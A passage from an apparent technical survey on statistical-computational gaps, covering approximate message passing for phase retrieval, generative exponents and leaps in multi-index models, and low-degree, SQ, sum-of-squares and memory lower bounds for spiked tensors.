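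Chen and colleagues use d neurons, one per coordinate, and perturb the weights of neuron j only with random sparse vectors that include coordinate j. For the s neurons whose coordinate is in the support of w, every perturbation then overlaps with that support. Without this restriction, two random sets of s coordinates would overlap with a probability of only about s²/d, so most perturbations would carry no signal and the sample size would rise by a factor of d/s². The algorithm keeps the s largest entries of each averaged gradient, selects the neuron for which they are strongest and copies the result to all the others. Two such steps are enough, provided that s is at least some small power of d.

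### Ordinary training

In practice, people train all layers together with a standard activation and loss, and pass over the same data many times without perturbing the weights. The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes a setup that differs in nearly all of these respects. They expect that a sufficiently wide network with random initial weights might not need fresh perturbations, because its neurons already point in many different directions. Their procedure is equivalent to training a network with as many neurons as there are copies, if groups of neurons share their gradients. It is still an open question whether plain single-pass SGD, repeated passes over small batches, or full-batch gradient descent can reach d^(k*/2). *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* contains a related conjecture that the randomness of small batches can replace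 the added noise if one averages the weights over time.

For k* = 2, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that gradient descent on a two-layer network reaches vanishing test error with about d samples and about d² time, up to logarithmic factors. Early in training, each neuron behaves much like a vector under power iteration, so the number of steps has to grow with d. The result holds for generic targets, including those that depend on several directions. It brings the theory closer to practice, but the layers are still trained one after the other.

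Very wide networks can also learn from fewer than d^(k*/2) samples. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models*, noisy gradient descent on such networks learns from a statistically optimal number of samples, but it requires exponential memory or running time, as exhaustive search does.

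## How do noise, several hidden directions and other input distributions change the gap?

Heavy noise can create a wide gap even for targets that an efficient method otherwise learns from order d samples. With several hidden directions, the difficulty depends on the hardest stage of learning, and finding the directions in stages can be much easier than looking for them all at once. With other input distributions, the method that needs the fewest samples may not be the fastest.

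### Two constants in phase retrieval

For targets with a generative exponent k* of 1 or 2, the number of samples needed grows as the same power of d for exhaustive search and the best efficient methods, so any gap must lie in the constant in front of d. Phase retrieval, y = |z|, has k* = 2, and its constants are known precisely in terms of α = n/d, the number of samples per dimension.

Without noise, exhaustive search recovers w exactly, up to its overall sign, for α above 1. It tries every pattern of signs for the n projections, and each pattern turns the labels into n linear equations for the d entries of w. Once n exceeds d, these equations almost surely have no solution unless the signs are all correct or all reversed.

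The standard efficient method is approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm from statistical physics. Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Phase retrieval in high dimensions*, computed its thresholds for several kinds of input, assuming a Gaussian hidden vector. The table gives samples per dimension.

| Inputs | Weak recovery, AMP | Full recovery, search | Full recovery, AMP |
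|---|---|---|---|
| Real Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | about 1.13 |
| Complex Gaussian | 1 | 2 | 2.027 |
| Real, orthogonal columns | 1.5 | 1 | 1.584 |
| Complex, orthogonal columns | 2 | 2 | 2.265 |

For real Gaussian inputs and d = 10,000, search needs about 10,000 samples and AMP about 11,300. The gap is wider if the columns of the n × d input matrix are orthogonal. Search still succeeds at α = 1, but AMP learns nothing until α = 1.5, the highest weak-recovery threshold among rotationally invariant input matrices. In simulations with dimensions of several thousand, AMP followed the predicted errors closely. It also recovered a natural image of 77 × 102 pixels perfectly from α = 2.3 upwards, using randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix as inputs. The predicted threshold for random matrices of the same kind is 2.265.

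### Approximate message passing

AMP keeps two vectors, an estimate v of the hidden direction and an estimate u of the n projections. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, scaled so that its entries have variance 1/d. Each round computes

v = Xᵀh(u, y) − (correction), then u = Xv − (correction).

The function h compares the estimated projections with the labels. In phase retrieval the label gives the size of a projection but not its sign, so h uses the expected sign. Up to scale,

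h(u, y) = (μ² + 1)·y·tanh(μuy) − μu,

where μ measures how much signal u currently contains. For small μ this is about μu(y² − 1), so the early rounds resemble power iteration on a matrix that gives each sample the weight y² − 1.

The corrections distinguish AMP from power iteration. Every round uses the same data, so part of the previous estimate comes back, and the corrections subtract it. The remainder behaves like ρ times the hidden vector plus Gaussian noise of fixed size, so ρ alone describes the progress of the whole run.

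Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) proved in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* that this works from a random start. At first, each round multiplies ρ by √(2α) and adds a random fluctuation of order 1/√d, so the signal grows only if α > 1/2. With α = 1 and d = 10,000, growth from 0.01 to order one takes about 13 rounds. For α between 1/2 and 1.13, ρ settles at a finite value. Just below 1.13, that value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92 with the hidden vector, and above 1.13 the correlation approaches one. Earlier proofs started from a spectral estimate and covered only a fixed number of rounds. For a spiked tensor of order 3 or more, the usual local methods need a much stronger signal to work from a random start, but here a random start adds only order log d rounds.

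Why does AMP stop at 0.92 when the data determine w completely? Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the best possible estimator has a squared correlation m that maximises

F(m) = m + log(1 − m) + 2α·Ψ(m).

Here Ψ(m) is the information that one label gives about a variable whose squared correlation with z is m. The expression m + log(1 − m) also appears in the exact threshold for the spiked tensor. AMP starts at m = 0 and moves up to the first local maximum of F, which is not always the global maximum. *Exact asymptotics for phase retrieval and compressed sensing with random generative priors* (2019) calls the resulting difference between the two full-recovery thresholds the algorithmic gap.

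Near m = 0, the first part of F is about −m²/2, and Ψ(m) is about ½(λ₁²m + λ₂²m² + …), where the λ_k are the coefficients that define the generative exponent. This gives three cases:

- If k* = 1, F rises from m = 0 for every α > 0, so AMP makes progress at any fixed number of samples per dimension.
- If k* = 2, F rises only once α exceeds 1/(2λ₂²). For phase retrieval λ₂² = 1, which gives the threshold 1/2.
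- If k* ≥ 3, m = 0 remains a peak for every α, and AMP fails with order d samples.

Near m = 1, the information in phase retrieval is about −½·log(1 − m) − log 2, where the log 2 accounts for the missing sign. F then behaves like −(α − 1)·log(1 − m) plus a constant. For α > 1, F grows without limit as m approaches 1, so perfect recovery is optimal. But AMP stops at a lower peak of F until α reaches 1.13.

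Without noise, lattice methods can overcome this obstacle, so the gap is convincing only when the labels are noisy. Noise of variance Δ in each label makes the peak near m = 1 finite, with a height of about (α − 1)·log(1/Δ) plus a constant. This peak remains the highest if Δ is small enough. At α = 1.1, a rough numerical evaluation gives a threshold of Δ ≈ 0.0002.

### Heavy noise

In phase retrieval the gap is a modest constant factor. For other even targets it grows without limit as the noise increases, as Defilippis and colleagues showed for the model

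y = √s·σ(z) + ξ,

where σ is an even function, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β* as the smallest power of σ that correlates with z² − 1:

β* = min{β ≥ 1 : E[σ(z)^β·(z² − 1)] ≠ 0}.

As s tends to zero, exhaustive search achieves weak recovery from order 1/s samples per dimension, but the best AMP algorithm needs order s^(−β*).

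The exponent comes from the condition for AMP to leave m = 0, which requires α to exceed 1 divided by the mean square of E[z² − 1 | y]. When s is small, the label's distribution depends only weakly on z, and one can expand this average in powers of √s:

E[z² − 1 | y] ≈ Σ_β s^(β/2)·μ_β·h_β(y)/√(β!), with μ_β = E[σ(z)^β·(z² − 1)].

All terms before β* vanish. The mean square of the first remaining term is s^(β*)·μ²/β*!, where μ is the value of μ_β at β = β*, so the AMP threshold is

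α ≈ β*! / (μ²·s^(β*)).

Search is less sensitive because it can use the correlation of y with Hermite polynomials of any degree. When the noise is heavy, Ψ(m) is about ½s·Σ c_k²m^k, where c_k is the coefficient of σ at h_k. The function F then depends only on the product αs, so the search threshold is proportional to 1/s.

Take the fourth Hermite polynomial, σ = h₄. For search,

F(m) ≈ m + log(1 − m) + αs·m⁴,

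which is the formula for a spiked tensor of order 4 with λ² = αs. The tensor's exact threshold therefore carries over, and search needs α ≈ 1.98/s. For AMP, h₄ itself is uncorrelated with z² − 1, but the average of h₄²·(z² − 1) is 8. So β* = 2, and the threshold is α ≈ 1/(32s²). In effect, AMP has to square the labels, which reduces the signal from order √s to order s while the noise stays of order one.

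When s = 0.0001, the noise is a hundred times as large as the signal, and search needs about 20,000 samples per dimension while AMP needs about 3 million. The formulas are accurate only for s well below 0.003, because h₄ occasionally takes very large values.

Noise has the opposite effect on a quadratic target. If σ = h₂, which is z² shifted and rescaled, then β* = 1 and both thresholds are 1/(2s). In this limit F has a single peak, as it does for a spiked matrix, and the gap disappears.

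The value of β* is 1 whenever σ has a degree-2 component. Defilippis and colleagues checked numerically that all even polynomials of degree below 20 have β* ≤ 2. Larger finite values exist but typically require fine-tuning, and β* is infinite when k* > 2. An even target with β* = 2 needs no such fine-tuning, since only its degree-2 coefficient has to vanish. For targets with k* > 2, Defilippis and colleagues expect a similar rule, with h_k* in place of z² − 1 and a sample size of order s^(−β*)·d^(k*/2), but they have not proved it.

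### Wide sums

The same exponent matters without any external noise if the label is a sum of many terms,

y = (σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_p·x)) / √p,

with p independent random directions. To a method looking for w₁, the other p − 1 terms act like Gaussian noise, much as the other components do in tensor decomposition. Their total variance is about one, while the first term has variance of order 1/p. This is the noisy single-index model with s = 1/p.

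For even σ, Defilippis and colleagues proved that AMP needs order p^(β*) samples per dimension to find the directions. Their analysis of the best possible estimator gives order p. With σ = h₄, p = 100 and d = 1,000, these rates give about 10 million samples for AMP and 100,000 for the best possible estimator, up to constants.

If σ is not even, a method can easily find the sum of all the directions. The hard step is specialisation, telling individual directions apart. A statistical-physics calculation, which assumes that the solution treats all p terms alike, predicts that the best estimator specialises at about p samples per dimension. AMP does so at order p only if β* = 1. For β* > 1, it remains unspecialised at least up to order p^(3/2). Whether its true threshold is again p^(β*) is open.

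### Learning in stages

These sums are multi-index models, in which the label depends on x through its projections onto several hidden directions w₁, …, w_r. When r is fixed, exhaustive search still needs only order d samples. An efficient method can use the directions it has already found to look for the others.

Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, give the example

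y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃,

where zᵢ is now the sign of wᵢ·x and the three directions are orthogonal. The directions w₂ and w₃ appear only in a product of three signs. A method that looks for everything at once has to use the third-degree average of the data, a noisy tensor of order 3, and needs order d^(3/2) samples. Two stages are cheaper:

1. Average y·x over the samples. The expected result is √(2/π)·w₁, and order d samples are enough to find w₁.
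2. Multiply each label by the estimated z₁. Since z₁² = 1, the new label is 1 + z₂z₃, a product of only two signs plus a constant. Its average with xxᵀ − I has the expected value (2/π)(w₂w₃ᵀ + w₃w₂ᵀ). This is a spiked matrix, so order d samples are again enough.

For d = 10,000, this reduces the number of samples needed from a million to about 10,000, up to constants. Small errors in the first stage weaken the signal only slightly, because if the estimate of w₁ is off by an angle φ, the estimated sign is wrong in a fraction φ/π of the samples.

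In this example, w₂ and w₃ can also be found without knowing w₁, because y² = 2 + 2z₂z₃. This shortcut disappears if the label takes only two values. Let y equal z₁ when z₂ = z₃, and otherwise choose y by a coin toss. The average label is then (z₁ + z₁z₂z₃)/2, and every function of y has the form a·y + b, so a single step would again need the third-degree average, while the two stages work as before.

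### The generative leap

Damian, Lee and Bruna turned this idea into a general exponent. Suppose a method has already found the subspace S. The leap from S is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the Hermite tensor of the remaining projections has a non-zero conditional mean given the label and the projection onto S. The method adds to S all directions that appear at this degree and repeats until it has found every direction. The largest leap is the generative leap k*, which for r = 1 is the generative exponent. In the example with coin tosses, the leaps are 1 and 2, so k* = 2.

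They proved that order d samples suffice if k* ≤ 2 and order d^(k*/2) otherwise, and that low-degree polynomials cannot succeed with a smaller power of d. More precisely, finding the hidden subspace to within error ε takes about d^(k*/2)/ε + d/ε² samples.

The partial trace works for single-index models but can fail when there are several hidden directions. For a parity of three signs, the expected tensor is a symmetrised product of w₁, w₂ and w₃. Setting two indices equal and summing gives zero, because it produces inner products of orthogonal vectors. Damian, Lee and Bruna instead compare samples in pairs, which unfolds the Hermite tensors into matrices. From the second stage on, their similarity function compares the samples' projections onto the directions already found as well as their labels, so the method never has to estimate how the label depends on those directions.

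A parity of r signs has k* = r, but many familiar targets have k* ≤ 2, including polynomials, intersections of half-spaces, and all continuous piecewise linear functions. The last group contains ReLU networks of any depth with bias terms, provided that they depend on the input only through a fixed number of projections. Order d samples are enough to find the relevant subspace for all of these familiar targets.

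The power of d can hide a large constant, however. With zᵢ = wᵢ·x, consider

y = z₁² + … + z_(r−1)² + sign(z₁z₂⋯z_r).

The sum of squares reveals the subspace spanned by the first r − 1 directions from about rd samples. But it is unchanged by rotations within that subspace, so it does not identify the individual directions, which the sign term depends on. Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that an efficient method needs at least order d·exp(r) samples here. The gap would then be exponential in the number of directions even though k* is only 2.

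### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Hermite polynomials suit Gaussian inputs. In *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025) argue that rotational symmetry is the more fundamental property, and they analyse every input distribution that has it. Under such a distribution, the input x is its length ‖x‖ times a direction that is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere and independent of the length.

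On the sphere, spherical harmonics replace the Hermite polynomials. The harmonics of degree ℓ are the degree-ℓ polynomials uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree, and there are about d^ℓ independent ones. Let Q_ℓ be the normalised harmonic of degree ℓ that depends only on the projection onto w. The signal at degree ℓ is ξ_ℓ², the mean square of the average of Q_ℓ given the label and the length ‖x‖. Unlike the coefficients λ_k², it can shrink as d grows.

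For degrees of at least 2, Joshi and colleagues obtain separate lower bounds for the two resources:

samples ≥ min over ℓ of d^(ℓ/2)/ξ_ℓ²,

running time ≥ min over ℓ of d^ℓ/ξ_ℓ²,

up to constants. Degree 1 has a slightly different formula, because recovering w always takes at least order d samples. The first bound applies to low-degree polynomials. The second counts statistical queries, as a proxy for running time. For every ℓ there are algorithms that match each bound, at least up to logarithmic factors.

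For Gaussian inputs with generative exponent k*, the signal ξ_ℓ² is of order d^(−(k*−ℓ)/2) at every degree ℓ ≤ k* with the same parity as k*. The sample size is d^(k*/2) at each of these degrees, but the running time for ℓ ≥ 2 is d^((k*+ℓ)/2), which increases with ℓ. A spectral method that uses degree 1 or 2 achieves both the optimal sample size, d^(k*/2), and the optimal running time, about d^(k*/2+1).

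Suppose now that someone normalises every input to length one before passing on the data, a common preprocessing step. The length contains no information about w by itself, and for large d it is nearly constant anyway. Yet without it the signal at degree ℓ drops to order d^(−(k*−ℓ)). For k* = 4 the costs are:

| Data and degree used | Samples | Running time | Both at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
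| With length, ℓ = 2 | d² | d³ | 10^6 and 10^9 |
| With length, ℓ = 4 | d² | d⁴ | 10^6 and 10^12 |
| Without length, ℓ = 2 | d³ | d⁴ | 10^9 and 10^12 |
| Without length, ℓ = 4 | d² | d⁴ | 10^6 and 10^12 |

Normalising the inputs does not change the best sample size, but in this case it raises the best running time by a factor of a thousand. This explains why the partial-trace algorithm for k* = 4 includes the factor ‖x‖² − d, which uses the input's length to reduce fourth-degree information to degree 2. It also explains why single-pass SGD is slow. Joshi and colleagues observe that replacing each input with its direction hardly changes SGD's dynamics. SGD takes order d^(k*) time, and within the statistical query framework no method that ignores the length can be faster.

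### Fewest samples or shortest running time

The lower bounds on samples and time can be smallest at different degrees. Going from degree 2 to degree 4 multiplies the numerator by d in the sample bound but by d² in the time bound. If the signal ξ_ℓ² grows by a factor between d and d², degree 4 needs fewer samples but degree 2 is faster. For example, if the signal grows by a factor of d^(3/2), degree 4 needs fewer samples by a factor of √d but more time by the same factor. For Gaussian single-index models, the signal grows only by a factor of d, so degree 4 does not need fewer samples.

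Joshi and colleagues show that the conflict can arise for single-index models with other rotationally symmetric inputs. With several hidden directions it can arise for Gaussian inputs too, and Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz construct an explicit case. Each label is a noisy parity of signs. With a small probability p it is a parity over a group of 4 directions, and otherwise over a group of 8, with 2 directions in common. The short parity is easier to find but appears in few labels, so its signal is only p². With p = d^(−3/2), the costs, up to logarithms in the running time, are:

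| Order of stages | Samples | Running time | Both at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long parity first | d⁴ | d⁸ | 10^8 and 10^16 |
| Short parity first | d⁵ | d⁷ | 10^10 and 10^14 |

If the method starts with the long parity, it uses degree 8, which takes d^(8/2) = d⁴ samples and d⁸ time. Finding the 2 missing directions of the short parity then takes another d⁴ samples, because the short parity appears in so few labels, but only d⁵ time. If the method starts with the short parity, it uses degree 4, and the weak signal multiplies both the samples and the time by 1/p² = d³, giving d⁵ samples and d⁷ time. Finding the 6 missing directions of the long parity then takes fewer samples and less time than the first stage, d³ and d⁶ respectively.

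Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz therefore define two leaps for multi-index models. For each set of directions that a method might already have found, they take the fewest samples needed to continue. The sample leap is the largest of these minimums, and the query leap is defined the same way for queries. In the example, the first order of stages attains the sample leap and the second attains the query leap. No known method attains both, and the lower bounds suggest that none can. But the two bounds come from different restricted classes of algorithms, so they don't prove that no algorithm can attain both.

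## Which classes of algorithm are proved to fail below the threshold?

Low-degree polynomials, statistical query (SQ) algorithms and sum-of-squares relaxations provably fail below the algorithmic threshold, and algorithms with little memory provably need many passes over the data. These theorems are unconditional, but each covers only its own class of algorithm. The claim that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds below the threshold is a conjecture.

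### The low-degree calculation

Suppose the entries of θ are ±1/√d. Let f be any polynomial of degree at most D in the entries of Y, normalized to have mean zero and variance one under pure noise. How far can a signal shift the mean of f?

With L for the likelihood ratio, the mean of f under the signal is the noise average of L·f. Split L into a polynomial L_D of degree at most D and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every such polynomial. Only L_D contributes, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean of f is at most

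√(E[L_D²] − 1).

Setting f to a multiple of L_D − 1 attains this bound. If E[L_D²] stays bounded as d grows, no polynomial of degree D separates signal from noise by more than a bounded number of standard deviations.

To find L_D, write L as an average over random vectors x:

L(Y) = E_x exp(s·g_x − s²/2), with s = λ√d and g_x = ⟨Y, x^⊗k⟩.

Under pure noise g_x is a standard Gaussian, and the exponential has a well-known expansion in Hermite polynomials:

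exp(s·g − s²/2) = Σ_j s^j · h_j(g)/√(j!).

Since g_x is linear in Y, h_j(g_x) is a polynomial of degree j in the data, and it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. One therefore obtains L_D by stopping the sum at j = D. Squaring L_D brings in a second, independent random vector x′. With t = ⟨x, x′⟩, the noise average of h_i(g_x)·h_j(g_x′) is t^(kj) if i = j and zero otherwise, which leaves

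E[L_D²] = Σ_{j ≤ D} (λ²d)^j · E[t^(kj)] / j!.

Without the cut-off, this sum would be E exp(λ²d·t^k), the quantity in the second-moment method. Rare pairs with a large overlap dominate that average when λ is large. Their effect appears in the high powers of t, which the cut-off removes.

What remains is to average the powers of t. The number d·t is a sum of d random signs, so its odd powers average to zero. Its even powers average to no more than those of a Gaussian with the same variance, which means

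E[t^m] ≤ (m − 1)!! / d^(m/2), where (m − 1)!! = 1·3·5⋯(m − 1).

Now write λ = c·d^((k−2)/4). All powers of d cancel, and the j-th term of the sum is at most

c^(2j) · (kj − 1)!! / j!.

For k = 4 the terms are 1, 3c², 52.5c⁴, 1732.5c⁶ and so on, and each is at most 16c²D times the one before. If c² is at most 1/(32D), every term is at most half its predecessor and the whole sum is at most 1 + 6c². For general k, the ratio of successive terms grows like j^((k−2)/2), and the same argument keeps the sum bounded as long as

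λ ≤ A·(d/D)^((k−2)/4),

where A depends only on k. Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira proved this in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019). They also proved a converse. If λ exceeds a larger constant times the same expression, the sum grows without limit as D grows, because a single term near the end is already about 2^D.

For k = 4, d = 10,000 and D = 20, the bound applies up to λ ≈ 4, where no polynomial of degree 20 shifts its mean by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Unfolding succeeds from λ = 100. The factor of 25 between them is a constant times √D, so it matters less as d grows.

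The formula has the same form as the best known trade-off between time and signal. The Kikuchi method at level L runs in time d^O(L) and succeeds once λ reaches a constant times (d/L)^((k−2)/4). If polynomials of degree D stand for algorithms that run in time about d^D, the lower bound matches the Kikuchi method both for constant L and for L growing like a power of d.

For matrices (k = 2), the ratio of successive terms stays below 2λ² for every j, so the sum is bounded when λ is below 1/√2, the BBP transition for noise with independent entries. Kunisky and colleagues proved this for every degree well below d/log d and for many distributions of the hidden vector, including sparse vectors in which a constant fraction of the entries is non-zero. When that fraction is below about 9%, exhaustive search detects some signals below the transition. The low-degree prediction is that any algorithm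 that detects signals below the transition needs nearly exponential time.

### The conjectural step

The calculation is a theorem about polynomials, but in 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that it extends to all efficient algorithms. Under this conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm reliably detects the signal in a sufficiently natural problem if E[L_D²] stays bounded for some D slightly above log d, such as (log d)^1.1. A stronger version equates degree D with a running time of about d^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "sufficiently natural", and counterexamples show that the conjecture is false in its original generality.

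*Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) still treats the conjecture as a heuristic that should hold for many natural problems, but says its rigorous implications are limited. It also points out that the usual evidence, a bound on E[L_D²], concerns means and variances, whereas a practical test compares the polynomial with a threshold. A few very large values can inflate the polynomial's variance without making the test fail. Proving that thresholded polynomials fail is harder and gives stronger evidence.

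### Single-index models

Damian and colleagues found almost the same sum for single-index models. For two candidate directions with overlap m, the second moment for n samples is (1 + Σ_k λ_k²m^k)^n. Let j of the n samples contribute their leading term, λ_k*²·m^k*, and average over m. The result is

E[L_D²] ≈ Σ_j (λ_k*²·n/d^(k*/2))^j · (k*j − 1)!! / j!,

where terms with odd k*j again vanish. This is the spiked-tensor sum with c² replaced by λ_k*²·n/d^(k*/2). The sum now stops at j = D/k*, because each factor uses up k* of the available degrees in x. The polynomials may depend on the labels in any way.

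For k* ≥ 2 and D = (log d)², such polynomials are no better than chance if n is smaller than d^(k*/2) by any fixed power of d. For any D well below √d, they cannot detect the signal reliably when

n ≤ d^(k*/2) / D^(k*/2−1).

The SQ theorem has a similar form. The oracle that answers the queries returns each average with an error about as large as n real samples would give. Damian and colleagues proved that if an algorithm asks d^r queries and its estimate has a noticeably larger overlap with w than a random vector has, then

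n ≥ C·(d/r²)^(k*/2) / λ_k*²,

where C depends only on k*. The argument lets the oracle answer every query as if the labels were independent of the inputs. This answer is allowed unless the hidden direction shifts the average by more than the permitted error. For a large set of nearly orthogonal directions, the corresponding data distributions are almost uncorrelated, so a single query can expose only a few of them. After polynomially many queries, most of the candidates remain.

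The two bounds depend differently on time. Raising r lowers the SQ bound by a factor of r^k*, while raising D lowers the low-degree bound by D^(k*/2−1). For k* = 4, setting r = 10 reduces the required n by a factor of 10,000, but setting D = 10 reduces it only by a factor of 10. Damian and colleagues believe the low-degree rate is correct because it agrees with the known algorithms for spiked tensors. They attribute the difference to the proofs, since the low-degree calculation averages over the overlaps of random directions, whereas the SQ proof uses the largest overlap within a fixed finite set.

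*Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* shows that, under mild conditions, one can convert SQ bounds into low-degree bounds and back, with some loss. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) uses this conversion to turn an SQ bound into a bound for polynomials whose degree is a small power of d. In the problem it studies, each label records which side of a hyperplane a point lies on, and some labels are wrong.

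### When the SQ bound is too high

For the spiked tensor itself, the result in the SQ model is different. Dudeja and Hsu treat each noisy copy of the tensor as one sample and determine the exact powers of d in the number of samples that an SQ algorithm with polynomially many queries needs. They also analyze asymmetric signals, where the hidden tensor is a product of k different vectors instead of k copies of θ.

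| Signal | SQ detection | SQ estimation | Known polynomial-time methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, symmetric | d | d² | d |
| k = 3, symmetric | d² | d² | d^(3/2) |
| k = 4, symmetric | d² | d³ | d² |
| k = 4, four different vectors | d⁴ | d⁴ | d² |

Only the detection bound for symmetric signals of even order matches the number of samples that real algorithms need. For an asymmetric signal, SQ algorithms need as many samples as they would if the tensor had no low-rank structure.

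For the spiked matrix, the excess comes from the SQ oracle's freedom to choose the direction of its error. Power iteration starts from a random unit vector, whose overlap with θ is about d^(−1/2), and multiplies it by the average of n copies. The signal contributes a vector of length d^(−1/2) along θ. The noise vector is much longer, with length √(d/n), but its direction is random, so its component along θ is only about n^(−1/2). The signal therefore prevails once n exceeds d. An SQ oracle may return an error vector of the same length √(d/n) that points directly against the signal. The algorithm then needs √(d/n) to be smaller than d^(−1/2), or n > d². For d = 10,000 this means 100 million copies, while 10,000 are enough for an ordinary eigenvector computation.

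A lower bound that known algorithms beat cannot be evidence of computational hardness, as Dudeja and Hsu acknowledge about their own result. A statistical query (SQ) bound is persuasive only for problems where the best known algorithms can also work with SQ answers, such as planted clique and sparse PCA. For other problems, it measures the added difficulty of tolerating errors that are not random, because an SQ algorithm cannot rely on sampling errors pointing in random directions.

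The theorem for single-index models compares the data with a null model, so it mainly measures how hard detection is. Damian and colleagues leave open whether SQ algorithms need more than d^(k*/2) samples for estimation. Their partial-trace algorithm estimates w from d^(k*/2) samples, so any higher requirement for SQ algorithms would again be an artefact of the adversarial errors.

### Sum-of-squares

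A sum-of-squares relaxation cannot distinguish signal from noise if pure noise admits a pseudo-expectation with a score as high as a real signal would produce. Proving a lower bound requires constructing such a pseudo-expectation. The standard method, pseudo-calibration, bases the construction on the model with a signal. For each polynomial p(x) in the signal x, it averages p(x) over random x, weighted by the likelihood ratio of the data Y for that x, and keeps only the part that has low degree in Y.

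For p = 1 the recipe gives L_D. A pseudo-expectation must assign the value 1 to the constant 1, so L_D must be close to one for typical noise. This holds if E[L_D²] tends to one. The hard part of the proof is to show that no square receives a negative value. *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) proves for several problems that a sum-of-squares lower bound holds whenever the value at p = 1 is close to one. Whether this is true for all sufficiently natural problems is open.

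For spiked tensors, *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* (2017) proved lower bounds that nearly match the known algorithms. These bounds were the first to suggest that a signal strength well below d^((k−2)/4) may require more than polynomial time. The paper also showed that, for a wide class of problems, spectral methods that use the eigenvalues of matrices whose entries are degree-D polynomials of the data are as powerful as sum-of-squares programs of size about d^D. General semidefinite programs therefore have no great advantage over spectral methods in these problems, and where one fails, the other probably does too.

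### Limited memory

Dudeja and Hsu (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, restrict an algorithm's memory instead of its operations. The algorithm makes T passes over n noisy copies of the tensor and keeps s bits between one copy and the next. It may update these bits by any rule, however hard to compute. If the product n·T·s is smaller than

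d^⌈(k+1)/2⌉

by a fixed power of d, the estimate is no better than a random guess for at least some hidden vectors. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

The proof gives each copy to a separate machine. The machines simulate the algorithm by writing its memory state on a shared blackboard, so each writes s·T bits in total. For even k, each bit carries only about d^(−(k/2+1)) units of information about θ. All n·T·s bits together therefore carry almost no information about θ unless n·T·s reaches d^(k/2+1).

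Gradient descent, power iteration and the partial-trace method need to store only about d numbers, up to logarithmic factors. For even k, any method with this little memory must satisfy n·T ≥ d^(k/2), up to factors smaller than any power of d, where n is the number of copies and T the number of passes. With k = 4, d = 10,000 and a million copies, this means about 100 passes. With 100 million copies, the bound requires only a few passes at most, and the partial-trace method needs only order log d, so the bound is tight at that point. For odd k, the bound appears to be too low by a factor of √d.

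This theorem separates the easy regime from the hard one without assuming any conjecture, but the separation is weak. It doesn't rule out a linear-memory algorithm that makes d^(k/2)/n passes, which would still run in polynomial time, whereas under the conjecture no polynomial number of passes is enough.

The low-degree method cannot give even this weak bound. T steps of power iteration compute a polynomial whose degree grows exponentially with T, so low-degree bounds rule out success only within about log d steps. Ruling it out within d^δ steps would require a bound for polynomials of degree exp(d^δ). No such bound can hold throughout the hard regime, because polynomials of much lower degree already succeed in part of it.

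For asymmetric signals, the product n·T·s of copies, passes and memory must reach d^k. When k is even, unfolding does this with d^(k/2) copies and memory for about d^(k/2) numbers. A method with much less memory needs either more copies or more passes. This explains why the successful algorithms use vectors far longer than the list of k·d numbers that define the signal.

### Estimation without detection

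Most of these bounds concern detection. A detection bound is usually evidence that estimation is hard too, but in some problems, such as tensor decomposition, detection is easy and estimation is hard, so no detection bound exists. Detection can even be harder than estimation, and *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (Fu and Sohn, 2026) mentions a recent example in which efficient estimation is possible although low-degree tests cannot detect the signal.

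Schramm and Wein introduced the direct approach in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020). They study the smallest mean squared error that a polynomial of degree at most D can achieve when estimating a hidden quantity, and compare it with the error of the constant polynomial equal to that quantity's average. The calculation is harder than for detection because the data contain a signal, so the entries of Y are not independent and the Hermite polynomials are not uncorrelated. They bound the error using joint cumulants, which are combinations of averages that vanish whenever the variables split into two independent groups.

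Fu and Sohn applied this method to spiked tensors whose hidden vector θ has independent entries with mean zero and moments that don't grow too fast. They proved that when λ is below a constant times (d/D)^((k−2)/4), polynomials of degree D estimate the product of two entries of θ no better than a constant does, up to a vanishing improvement. The formula is the same as for detection. For Gaussian entries, their theorem covers degrees up to about d^0.09, a limit that probably comes from the proof. Earlier work had covered degrees up to about √d, but only for a uniformly random direction and odd k.

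Hopkins stated the conjecture for detection, and there is no official version for estimation yet, although researchers interpret the estimation bounds in the same way.

### The sparse spiked tensor

In the sparse spiked tensor, detection and estimation come apart. Suppose that about s of the d coordinates form a hidden set, and that the signal raises every tensor entry whose k indices all lie in this set by an amount β. The noise entries are independent with variance one. When s is much larger than √d but much smaller than d, Fu and Sohn proved that low-degree estimation has a sharp threshold at

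β = (d/s²)^((k−1)/2) / √(e·k(k−1)).

Just below the threshold, polynomials of degree up to order β^(−2/(k−1)) reveal almost nothing about which coordinates belong to the set, while just above it, a polynomial of degree proportional to log d identifies nearly all of them. Colour coding, which Li also used for the ordinary spiked tensor, turns this polynomial into a polynomial-time algorithm. Earlier work had determined only the power of d in the threshold, and a heuristic analysis of approximate message passing had predicted the constant.

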